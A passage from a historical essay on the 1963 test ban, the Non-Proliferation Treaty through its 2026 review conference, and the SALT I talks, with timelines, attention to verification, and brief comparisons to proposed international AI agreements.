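Khrushchev followed it up on 19 December. With Cuba settled, he wrote, the two governments could "solve a far simpler question", and he offered two or three inspections a year. This was a concession, because he had refused all inspections since late 1961. He believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had hinted at accepting between two and four. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied on 28 December that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy accepted that Soviet officials could take precautions against spying while they escorted inspectors to a site. He also wanted the right to inspect tremors outside the usual earthquake zones, because an unexplained tremor there would be especially suspicious, though he recognised that it might occur near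 a secret military base.

American and Soviet officials met ten times between 14 and 31 January 1963, and British representatives joined partway through. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 seismic stations, and both sides exchanged data on possible sites for black boxes. Moscow then ended the meetings. American officials thought Moscow still wanted a treaty and was hoping that the other countries in the disarmament committee at Geneva would press Washington to lower its demands.

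By April 1963, six months after the crisis, the two governments still had no agreement on testing and disagreed about what to discuss first. Moscow wanted to settle the number of inspections before the details, while the West wanted to settle most of the details first. In a second *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, dated 11 April, Kennedy attributed the dispute over Dean's remarks to "an honest misunderstanding". Four days later he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, sent a joint letter, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). They mentioned the idea of a single quota for several years, to be used flexibly, and offered to send senior envoys to Moscow. After the ambassadors delivered the letter, Kennedy told reporters that he was not "overly sanguine", according to a newspaper report in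 Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

### The June speech and the hotline

On 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for a relaxation of tension and announced that the three governments would hold talks in Moscow. He also promised that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. This was a smaller concession than it seemed. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, an internal account, explains that officials expected the Soviet Union to begin a new series of tests soon, while the United States would not be ready to test in the atmosphere until the summer of 1964. Even so, Khrushchev later called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt.

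Ten days later, on 20 June, American and Soviet representatives in Geneva signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) to set up the hotline. The memorandum entered into force the same day. During the missile crisis, messages between the leaders had passed through embassies and taken hours to arrive. According to FAS's *Hotline*, the American government wanted to reserve the new link mainly for a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. Kennedy called it a "limited but practical step forward".

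The case that the crisis led to an agreement is stronger for the hotline. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, traces the idea to talks on surprise attack that began in 1954, and notes that American and Soviet disarmament drafts of early 1962 already included rapid communications between heads of state. But those drafts were plans for general disarmament and had little chance of adoption. The crisis gave both governments a reason to agree on this one item separately, which they did less than eight months after it ended. The agreement needed no inspectors or Senate approval, and it left every weapon in place, so strictly speaking it was not an arms control agreement. The two governments modernised the hotline in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

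### Ten days in Moscow

American officials expected little from the Moscow talks. On 13 June their chief negotiator, Averell Harriman, suggested either staying at home if they expected a refusal or treating the trip as a propaganda exercise. About a day later, Khrushchev mentioned a partial ban to the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he publicly offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He no longer demanded a halt to underground tests, though he vaguely linked the ban to a non-aggression pact between the two alliances.

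Khrushchev received Harriman and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, on 15 July. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev immediately refused any inspections and withdrew his earlier offer of two or three. When Harriman promised that the inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev compared them to a cat that claims to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room to watch the cat, but Khrushchev said it would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away.

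Neither side tried very hard to win the argument over inspections. Harriman and Hailsham said their governments preferred a complete ban but would accept one limited to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where no inspections were needed. By 6.20 that evening, the two sides had dropped the issue, which had blocked a treaty for nearly five years.

They then had to agree on a text, and they worked from the Western draft of August 1962. Harriman and Fisher reported in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18* that the drafting committee had already settled most of the first article, which contains the ban. Khrushchev agreed to remove the Soviet draft's mention of France, which was not at the talks. The Americans had wanted an exception for peaceful explosions, which some engineers hoped to use for large excavations. They gave it up in return for a right to withdraw from the treaty.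 Khrushchev did not insist on the non-aggression pact.

The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, ten days after the talks began. The American, Soviet and British foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. It bans any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, and any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting it. It has no end date and no international inspectors, and each party relies on national technical means to monitor the others.

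Leaving out underground tests also helped Kennedy at home. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, had argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" would preserve superiority. The Acronym Institute (2007) describes a recording of Kennedy discussing their opposition on 9 July, just before the talks. The chiefs eventually supported the treaty on conditions including better monitoring. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

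| Starting event | Date | Time to signature | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nehru's appeal | 2 April 1954 | 9 years 4 months | 9 years 6 months |
| First formal Soviet proposal | 10 May 1955 | 8 years 3 months | 8 years 5 months |
| Start of the Geneva negotiations | 31 October 1958 | 4 years 9 months | 4 years 11 months |
| Western draft of a partial ban | 27 August 1962 | 11 months | 13 months |
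| End of the missile crisis | 28 October 1962 | 9 months | 11 months |
| Start of the Moscow talks | 15 July 1963 | 3 weeks | 12 weeks |

The first formal proposal is the fairest starting point, because the same governments kept discussing the same subject from then on. The treaty looks sudden only when measured from the starting point in the last row, and those three weeks depended on the earlier work covered by all the other rows.

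### How much of this was Cuba?

The crisis affected the leaders. Khrushchev's offer of inspections in December was a change of policy, and he connected it to Cuba himself. Burr and Montford agree that the danger increased both sides' interest in a test ban. But the December offer did not lead to the treaty, which was much closer to what the leaders had discussed before the crisis. Khrushchev also continued to reject a partial ban until late spring. If fear alone had changed his mind, he would more likely have accepted one in the winter, when the memory was fresh.

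The important change between October and July was that Khrushchev stopped demanding an end to underground tests. He may have done so because both countries had just finished a great deal of testing, and he told Harriman that more was hardly necessary. Another possible reason appears in the American memorandum of 21 August. It reports that officials had told the Soviet ambassador that the United States led in small nuclear weapons and that a partial ban would help Moscow catch up. Underground tests, which a partial ban allowed, were suited to developing these weapons. The memorandum's author was unsure whether the Americans had also promised to go slowly with their own underground tests.

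The timing of the test ban fits Moscow's quarrel with China better than it fits the Cuban crisis. Chinese and Soviet delegations were holding bitter talks in Moscow at about the same time as the test ban negotiations. Western officials made informed guesses about Soviet motives. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman suggested that Khrushchev wanted nearly every country to sign so that China, which was working on a bomb, would be isolated. A Soviet journalist, Yuri Zhukov, encouraged this view by telling Harriman that "all 130 countries" should join. But Harriman called his own theory "too nebulous" to act on, and Khrushchev brushed off his attempts to discuss China. *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30* records a broader explanation that Duncan Wilson, a British official, gave to an American friend. Wilson thought Moscow's motives were one part worry about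 China, one part a wish to save money, and one part a real desire for better relations.

Soviet leaders also worried about West Germany. They feared that a shared NATO nuclear force at sea, which Washington was proposing, would bring it closer to a bomb, and in April 1963 they sent a formal complaint about the plan. A treaty that made it harder for new countries to test could help prevent this, as American analysts had pointed out in 1958. Kennedy wanted such a treaty too, but he was worried about different countries. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

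Public anger over fallout helps explain why the treaty banned only the tests that cause it, but explains the timing less well, because protests had been going on since 1954. Kennedy argued in his letter of 8 October that such a ban would be valuable even if underground tests continued. The ban gave the governments a popular agreement that restricted their militaries fairly little. The final negotiations moved quickly because, after years of technical talks, both sides knew by 1963 exactly which tests they could monitor from home.

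The Cuban missile crisis probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to conclude a test ban, and some of the goodwill in Kennedy's June speech may have come from it. But the crisis produced neither the draft treaty nor the compromise that made signing possible, and China and the long deadlock over inspections better explain why Khrushchev moved when he did. A story in which a scare leads to a treaty in nine months should therefore include several years of earlier proposals and an easier part of the problem that the governments can settle without inspectors.

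### Underground tests and the comprehensive ban

The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the arms race continued as both superpowers moved their tests underground, where testing became routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, in a passage that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, judges that the treaty "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race" but slowed the spread of weapons by making tests more expensive. Some underground tests also leaked radioactive gas and dust across borders. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that spared Washington and Moscow public criticism over these possible breaches of the treaty.

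More than 100 countries joined the test ban, but France and China refused. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, just over a year after the treaty entered into force, and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France conducted about 50 in the South Pacific. The two countries most determined to build up their arsenals were outside the agreement, and isolating China did not stop its programme.

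The parties to the 1963 treaty promised to keep seeking a ban on all tests. In January 1991 other countries tried to extend the treaty to underground tests, but the United States blocked the change. A separate agreement, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in September 1996, 41 years after the first Soviet proposal. It uses a vote to decide on inspections, instead of the quotas disputed in earlier talks. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet*, any party may request an inspection, and if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve, the country concerned cannot refuse access to the suspected site. The inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

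That procedure is not yet available, because the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. At the start of 2025, nine of those ratifications were still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. The comprehensive ban is still not in force more than 30 years after the Cold War ended, and long after seismologists learned to detect most explosions above one kiloton.

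## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1958 to 1970

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, usually called the NPT, opened for signature on 1 July 1968, almost 23 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. Parties that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, but they promise not to pass them on or help others build them. All other parties promise not to acquire any.

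After the Baruch Plan failed, no government proposed a limit on the spread of nuclear weapons until 1957, and by then the Soviet Union and Britain had built their own. Over the next nine years, governments argued mostly about whether NATO could share American nuclear weapons with West Germany. Negotiators then needed nearly two more years to agree on inspections and on what countries without nuclear weapons would get in return for agreeing not to acquire them.

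### The Irish resolutions

In August 1957, the Western powers included a clause on the spread of nuclear weapons in a larger disarmament plan. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, addressed the issue separately. In October 1958 he suggested a UN resolution, which American diplomats initially opposed, according to *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. In a telegram published by the National Security Archive, the State Department objected to "implied moral commitments" that might later limit how Western countries could defend themselves.

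The United States had begun to share nuclear weapons with its allies and did not want a resolution to interfere. In *Article Review Forum 68* (ed. Thomas Maddux and Diane Labrosse, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti traces the sharing to the crises of 1956 and 1957, which had badly strained NATO. By 1960, a congressional committee that inspected bases in Europe had found that American control over some of the weapons was dangerously weak.

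The United States reluctantly supported Aiken's 1959 resolution but withheld its support from his 1960 resolution, although Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway voted for it. On 4 December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously approved a third version, which called for an agreement in which nuclear states would not give up control of their weapons or share the information needed to make them, and other states would not make them or acquire control of them. The Irish diplomat Ronan (1961) reported in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that Aiken's delegation had arrived in New York with a draft that also mentioned inspection. The final version left this out.

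The unanimous vote concealed a disagreement about what "control" meant. American officials thought a country could put nuclear weapons on an ally's territory, or even share ownership of them, without giving up control, but Soviet officials did not.

### A shared fleet and the German question

The Multilateral Force (MLF) was an American plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles. Several allies would jointly pay for and own the fleet, and each ship would have a multinational crew. The United States would keep a veto over firing the missiles.

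The plan was itself meant partly to stop West Germany from building a bomb. Kennedy told Andrei Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, that one purpose was "to make it less possible for the Germans to press for nuclear weapons", according to the Wilson Center. Britain and France had their own weapons, and West Germany was the only other ally that had consistently sought a larger nuclear role. Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, attributed this to Germany's exposed position and its desire for status, but he did not expect it to build its own nuclear force in foreseeable circumstances.

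Moscow saw the fleet as a way for Germans to gain a share of control over nuclear weapons. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and the West German government still did not accept the borders drawn after the war. The Americans added to Soviet concern by keeping open what they called the European option, under which a politically united Western Europe might take over the fleet and decide by majority vote when to use it, without an American veto.

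Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Gromyko began discussing a joint declaration in Geneva in March 1962. Rusk said that the United States did not intend to give nuclear weapons to the German army, directly or indirectly. Gromyko wanted to rule out transfers through alliances as well, and in May 1963 the Soviet government asked for a ban on even "incidental access". When Rusk offered in December 1964 to build safeguards into the fleet, Gromyko replied that locks and technical devices were no protection, because a government could change its policy. He called the fleet a "hostile act" in any form. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recorded these exchanges in a secret internal history.

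The Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that allowed the fleet. But West Germany's foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, said that the fleet had to exist before his country could promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

### China's test and the argument in Washington

In April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson decided to keep pursuing the fleet and try to finish the negotiations that year. His disarmament agency thought this was a mistake. In June its deputy director, Adrian Fisher, warned that if Washington seemed to abandon non-proliferation for NATO's sake, it would give "a green light to states now poised at the point of decision". In August the agency predicted a world of ten nuclear powers, and later 20. The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted any concession that might upset the talks about the fleet.

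China tested its first bomb on 16 October. Five weeks later, Rusk asked his colleagues whether the United States should keep opposing the spread of nuclear weapons. He did not see why America should be the one that had to use nuclear weapons against China, and he suggested that India and Japan might do well to have their own. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara doubted that either would ever have an adequate deterrent. The group decided to keep the existing policy.

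Johnson also appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary. In January 1965 it recommended a much stronger effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even to friendly countries. Johnson kept the report secret and did not adopt it at once. In April his senior officials still supported a shared force, though they were now willing to consider a treaty that neither permitted nor forbade it. The Chinese test had made the problem more urgent, but Washington took another two years to remove the main obstacle.

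### Two incompatible drafts

The Western allies could not agree among themselves either. Britain wanted to close off the European option, and in July 1965 the American ambassador in London warned of a "collision course". The United States presented its own draft in Geneva on 17 August, and the British delegate publicly criticised the part that kept the option open. The Soviet Union submitted a rival draft on 24 September.

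| | American draft, August 1965 | Soviet draft, September 1965 | Treaty of 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | None into the "national control" of a state without the bomb | None to such states or groups of states, or to allied military units | None to any recipient |
| Shared NATO fleet | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Inspection | Parties help to apply international safeguards | None | Compulsory for parties without the bomb |

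By this time the fleet was unlikely ever to sail. Johnson had stopped pressing the allies to adopt it, and William Foster, Fisher's superior, complained in April 1965 that Washington was blocking a treaty to defend "an undertaking which may never come to pass". But German leaders still wanted it, and American officials did not want to be seen trading away an ally's interests to Moscow.

### The compromise of 1966

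The talks began to make progress in July 1966, when a Soviet diplomat asked whether the Americans would accept a ban on transfers if Moscow changed its language on consultations within NATO. A few days later, Fisher showed the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, a much simpler clause. It barred nuclear states from transferring weapons to non-nuclear states, and it did not define control or mention alliances. Fisher called it a personal idea so that either government could disown it. Roshchin thought it was a step forward but too weak on alliances. By late August Fisher had concluded that a treaty was possible if Washington addressed that concern, and he recommended telling Moscow at the highest level that the United States was not considering joint ownership of nuclear weapons.

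In October, Rusk decided that the treaty would bar the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, including a multilateral fleet. In return, Moscow stopped trying to prevent NATO governments from consulting each other about nuclear plans, and it tolerated the weapons already in Germany under American custody. American lawyers also preserved a limited European option. According to a paper published by the National Security Archive, a fully federated Europe could inherit the nuclear weapons of a member such as Britain or France.

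This was a good exchange for both governments. The United States gave up a fleet it had not built, and American officials told their allies that no more than two allied governments had still wanted to keep the option open, according to another National Security Archive document. West Germany got a seat on a new NATO nuclear planning group instead of a share in the missiles, and was not satisfied. In early 1967 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger accused the superpowers of "atomic complicity". In a note held by the National Security Archive, an American official drafting a reply admitted that Washington was "victimized by our previous record" of supporting German interests.

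On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet delegates presented identical drafts. They had left the article on inspection blank.

### Inspecting civilian industry

The missing article concerned safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. A government declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and keeps accounts of whatever enters, leaves or changes form. IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. For plutonium, they aim to detect the loss of about eight kilograms, roughly the amount the IAEA assumes a first bomb might require, in time for other governments to react. If a government can't or won't explain a discrepancy, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security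 Council.

Governments keep their own reactors and fuel under this system, an arrangement that the American consultants of 1946 had thought too weak. The system's main weakness turned out to be that countries could build secret sites. Iraq was a party to the treaty, but inspectors discovered the extent of its weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA later offered countries an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

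In the 1960s, negotiators struggled over inspections because countries without the bomb would have to open their nuclear plants to inspectors while the nuclear powers would not. American allies expected this to look discriminatory, so in its 1965 draft the United States only asked governments to help with inspections. Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, was "dismayed" by the change and pushed to restore compulsory safeguards. Western European countries did not want the IAEA to replace their regional inspectorate, Euratom, but the Soviet Union objected that relying on Euratom would let allies inspect one another. Governments also worried that inspectors would learn industrial secrets. In December 1967, President Johnson offered to put American civilian plants under IAEA safeguards too, and Britain made a similar offer.

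In January 1968 the negotiators filled in the blank article. Each country without nuclear weapons would have to reach an agreement with the IAEA, either alone or together with other countries, which gave Euratom a role.

### Peaceful technology and disarmament

The countries without nuclear weapons wanted more than equal treatment in inspections. In November 1965 the General Assembly had asked for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations", and both superpowers voted for the resolution. The final treaty recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and encourages governments to share the technology. It also commits all parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. BASIC, a British security think tank, says the countries without nuclear weapons received these promises in return for giving up the bomb and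 accepting safeguards.

This bargain defines the duties of countries without nuclear weapons more precisely than those of the nuclear powers. A country without them must negotiate an inspection agreement within a fixed period and accept inspections under it. The nuclear powers must negotiate about disarmament, but the treaty sets no date by which the talks must succeed. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) argues that the textbook image of three equal pillars (non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful technology) is convenient for diplomats but hides a conflict between stopping the spread of weapons and ending the superpowers' arms race.

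Peaceful nuclear explosions were another problem, because a device for excavation is indistinguishable from a bomb. In August 1966, Fisher proposed that only the nuclear powers should set them off, as a service to other countries and under international observation. The treaty adopted this approach.

### India's objections

India had campaigned for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it wanted the nuclear powers to accept real limits too. An Indian draft circulated in July 1966 would have stopped the production of bomb material, legally obliged the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals, and applied safeguards to every country's nuclear plants. The other non-aligned countries in Geneva shared many of these ideas but never agreed on a joint draft.

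India also had a security problem that the treaty did not solve. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China now had the bomb. In October 1964 an American committee considered four policies towards India. It rejected both helping India to build nuclear weapons and imposing sanctions to stop it, and recommended private assurances of American support. The Joint Chiefs opposed any treaty promise that might oblige the United States to take military action. The assurance offered to non-nuclear parties instead gave India little reason to sign. In June 1968 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union promised to seek action through the Security Council if anyone threatened or attacked such a party with nuclear weapons.

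In July 1966 Pakistan accused India of planning an underground test that India would call peaceful. The US government had no evidence for this and thought the accusation unhelpful. In May 1974 India, which has never joined the treaty, did test a nuclear device and called the test a peaceful explosion.

### Why the superpowers worked together

Political scientists have usually explained the NPT either as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else or as a grand bargain that most countries accepted willingly. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to argue that neither explanation is sufficient without the other.

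In their model, most governments would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than build a bomb and see their neighbours do the same. They will forgo the bomb if they expect others to. A few governments want one regardless, and if nobody stops them, the others may reconsider. The superpowers therefore have to coerce those few, which they can manage only because most countries comply without coercion.

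The superpowers also have to work together to coerce other countries. If Washington threatened to abandon an ally that was building a bomb, Moscow could offer that ally protection or technology, and Washington might lose the ally without stopping the bomb. The same would apply to Moscow and its allies. Coe and Vaynman call the solution collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding privately, sometimes disguised it, and acted at other countries' expense.

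The United States and the Soviet Union could have colluded in the 1950s to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but each then saw advantages in helping selected friends acquire them. Coe and Vaynman think that the experience with France and China changed the superpowers' minds. Both countries became more defiant towards their superpower allies as they acquired the bomb, and Washington and Moscow learned that a nuclear-armed ally was harder to manage.

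Nuti finds this too narrow. He thinks the decisive change was that Soviet missiles could now reach the United States, which made sharing nuclear weapons with allies much riskier for Washington. He also thinks Moscow worried mainly about Germany. He cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat had said an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one could bring on a third world war. Moscow refrained from criticising India's nuclear test in 1974.

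The negotiating record supports Nuti's account of Soviet motives. From 1962 to 1965 Gromyko complained mainly about Germany, and in September 1963 he was ready to make an agreement without France or China. American officials were more worried about the general spread of nuclear weapons, especially to India. But the superpowers could want the same treaty for different reasons, so the objection does not undermine Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why each needed the other's help.

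The American restraint that Daniel Kokotajlo cites as a precedent for *AI 2040* was modest. The United States gave up the right to share its nuclear weapons but kept all of them, and the heaviest obligations fell on countries without nuclear weapons. The agreement in *AI 2040* would make the United States and China stop their own most advanced work, which the NPT never required of the superpowers.

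### From signature to 191 parties

About 60 countries signed the treaty on the first day. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency listed nine "problem countries" in 1968: Australia, Brazil, West Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Romania and Yugoslavia. Seven of them eventually joined, but West Germany ratified only in 1975, Japan in 1976 and Brazil in 1998. Johnson had hoped for quick approval by the US Senate, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed it until March 1969. The treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970.

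| Starting event | Date | Time to signature | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Hiroshima | 6 August 1945 | 22 years 11 months | 24 years 7 months |
| Western disarmament plan | 29 August 1957 | 10 years 10 months | 12 years 6 months |
| Irish proposal | October 1958 | about 9 years 9 months | about 11 years 5 months |
| Irish resolution | 4 December 1961 | 6 years 7 months | 8 years 3 months |
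| American draft treaty | 17 August 1965 | 2 years 10 months | 4 years 7 months |
| Identical drafts | 24 August 1967 | 10 months | 2 years 6 months |

The Irish proposal is the fairest starting point, because it separated non-proliferation from general disarmament and led directly to the resolution on which the superpowers based their talks. Starting with the Western plan would add only about a year.

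France and China, two of the five recognised nuclear powers, did not join until 1992, more than two decades after the treaty took effect. The treaty initially ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. *A subtle call to greatness* attributes the extension to American diplomats outmanoeuvring a large majority of the world's states. The treaty now has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

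The parties review the treaty about every five years, and any joint document needs consensus. The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, produced four drafts but did not submit the last for adoption. While trying to win agreement, he had removed earlier drafts' calls for a successor to New START and for policies against using nuclear weapons first.

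The final dispute was over a line saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Iran refused and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants. Goodman notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue (*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). Chatham House also blames the nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament (*Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026). Chatham House's explanation fits the deleted passages, though consensus rules allow one government to block a document that everyone else would accept. The treaty remains in force, and the next conference is due in 2031.

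### What would have happened anyway

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 20 that the disarmament agency had warned of in 1964 or the 15 to 25 that Kennedy had feared. Five had tested them before the treaty opened for signature, and Israel had probably built its first by then. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built theirs later, and South Africa has since dismantled its bombs.

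But the forecasts are a poor measure of what the treaty achieved. The officials who made them were arguing for action and had reason to stress the danger. Many countries that signed had no strong wish for a bomb, and Hughes had already judged that West Germany would probably not build one. Governments that wanted nuclear weapons badly enough could stay outside, as India, Israel and Pakistan did, or join and cheat. Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's plants in 1991, before either had joined the NPT, and South Africa dismantled its bombs before it signed. In these cases, joining the treaty confirmed a decision the governments had already made.

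American pressure is another possible explanation. Bell and colleagues (2023) credit the success of non-proliferation policy to American military, economic and nuclear-industrial power, supported by political consensus at home. After failing to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from acquiring nuclear weapons, the United States also made private deals with them, asking them not to test the weapons or reveal them openly. These deals did not depend on the treaty.

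Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies. They tested their theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules. The size of the reduction is partly inferred from their model, since nobody can observe the same decades without a treaty. But American pressure is part of their explanation, so evidence that the pressure worked does not count against their conclusion. The treaty probably helped by giving the United States a rule to enforce and cautious governments a way to check their neighbours.

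That help depended on the superpowers continuing to cooperate. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, described Russia and China as "spoilers" of sanctions against proliferation that they had once supported. If Coe and Vaynman are right, this is more dangerous to the treaty than another conference that ends without a final document, because countries that gave up the bomb assuming their neighbours would too may no longer be confident that anyone will stop those neighbours from building one.

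## US-Soviet missile treaties, 1967 to 2026

On 1 July 1968, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would hold talks on limiting their long-range missiles. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers. In 1987 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a whole class of missile. In each case two roughly equal rivals limited weapons that both already had, which is the situation most imagined AI treaties assume.

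### From Glassboro to Helsinki

Johnson had proposed talks to "curb the strategic arms race" in a letter of 21 January 1967 to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, according to the Office of the Historian's *193. Editorial Note*. The two men met that June in Glassboro, New Jersey. The Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that the United States would respond to such defences by adding missiles. Kosygin was not persuaded, because he thought weapons that saved lives were the wrong ones to limit.

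Soviet leaders then delayed for a year. According to the Office of the Historian, they linked the talks to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. They also had a military reason to wait, because an early freeze would have preserved a large American lead. In mid-1966 the Soviet Union had about 250 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and the United States had more than 900. By September 1968 the Soviet total was about 900, while the American total had stopped at 1,054.

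On 20 August 1968, just before the two governments were to announce a summit and the opening of the talks, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Johnson called off the announcement. On 20 January 1969, the day Richard Nixon became president, the Soviet Foreign Ministry said it was willing to talk (Russian Life, 2007). Nixon's officials took most of that year to prepare, and the talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November. The invasion therefore explains about five months of the 15-month delay, and American preparations explain the rest.

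### What parity changed

The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office attributes Nixon's decision to take part to the arrival of parity, meaning that each country could absorb a devastating first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable force. Parity in this sense did not require equal numbers. The United States was no longer adding launchers, so a freeze would barely constrain it and would stop the Soviet buildup, while the Soviet Union could accept a freeze without accepting inferiority.

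This kind of parity made bargaining easier because, once both sides could retaliate, a few hundred extra missiles made little difference. Rivals in AI may not have the same reassurance. In *AI 2027*, the weaker government has nothing like a missile force that could survive an attack and retaliate.

Missile defences threatened parity because a country that destroyed most of its rival's missiles in a first strike could then shoot down the rest, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. But neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a defence that worked well, and in August 1969 the American programme survived in the Senate by a single vote. Both governments could therefore give up large defences without losing much.

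Moscow wanted to limit only missile defences, while Washington wanted to limit offensive missiles as well. After private talks between Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, they settled in May 1971 on a treaty for defences and a temporary freeze for offensive missiles. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

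The ABM Treaty limited each country to 200 interceptors, later reduced to 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The interim agreement banned new ICBM silos for five years and allowed more missiles on submarines only if a country retired older launchers. This left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 ICBM launchers and up to 950 on submarines, compared with 1,054 and 710 for the United States. The United States accepted the gap partly because it had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover. Congress approved the freeze but asked for equal limits in any later treaty.

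| Starting event | Date | Time to signature | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal for a freeze, made in Geneva | 21 January 1964 | 8 years 4 months | 8 years 8 months |
| Johnson's letter to Kosygin | 21 January 1967 | 5 years 4 months | 5 years 8 months |
| Announcement of talks | 1 July 1968 | 3 years 11 months | 4 years 3 months |
| Start of talks | 17 November 1969 | 2 years 6 months | 2 years 11 months |

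Johnson's letter is the fairest starting point, since the correspondence it began led directly to the talks.

### Counting launchers from orbit

Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Both governments relied on national technical means, mainly photographic satellites. A missile silo was a deep concrete shaft with a heavy lid, usually with a fence and an access road. It took many months to build, so a satellite had several chances to photograph it before it was finished. Missile submarines came from only a few shipyards, and the radars needed for missile defence were enormous.

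The negotiators chose limits that satellites could check. They counted launchers rather than missiles because a satellite could see a silo but not a spare missile in a warehouse. The treaty text reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies also forbids each side from interfering with the other's monitoring or using deliberate concealment that impedes it. An exception for existing construction practices let Soviet shipyards continue to assemble submarines under a roof. A joint commission would discuss any complaints.

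This arrangement largely avoided the transparency-security trade-off, because satellites were already taking pictures and an agreement revealed few new targets to an enemy. It also suited Soviet secrecy. The negotiators used American figures for both sides' forces, and the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of Soviet civilian diplomats.

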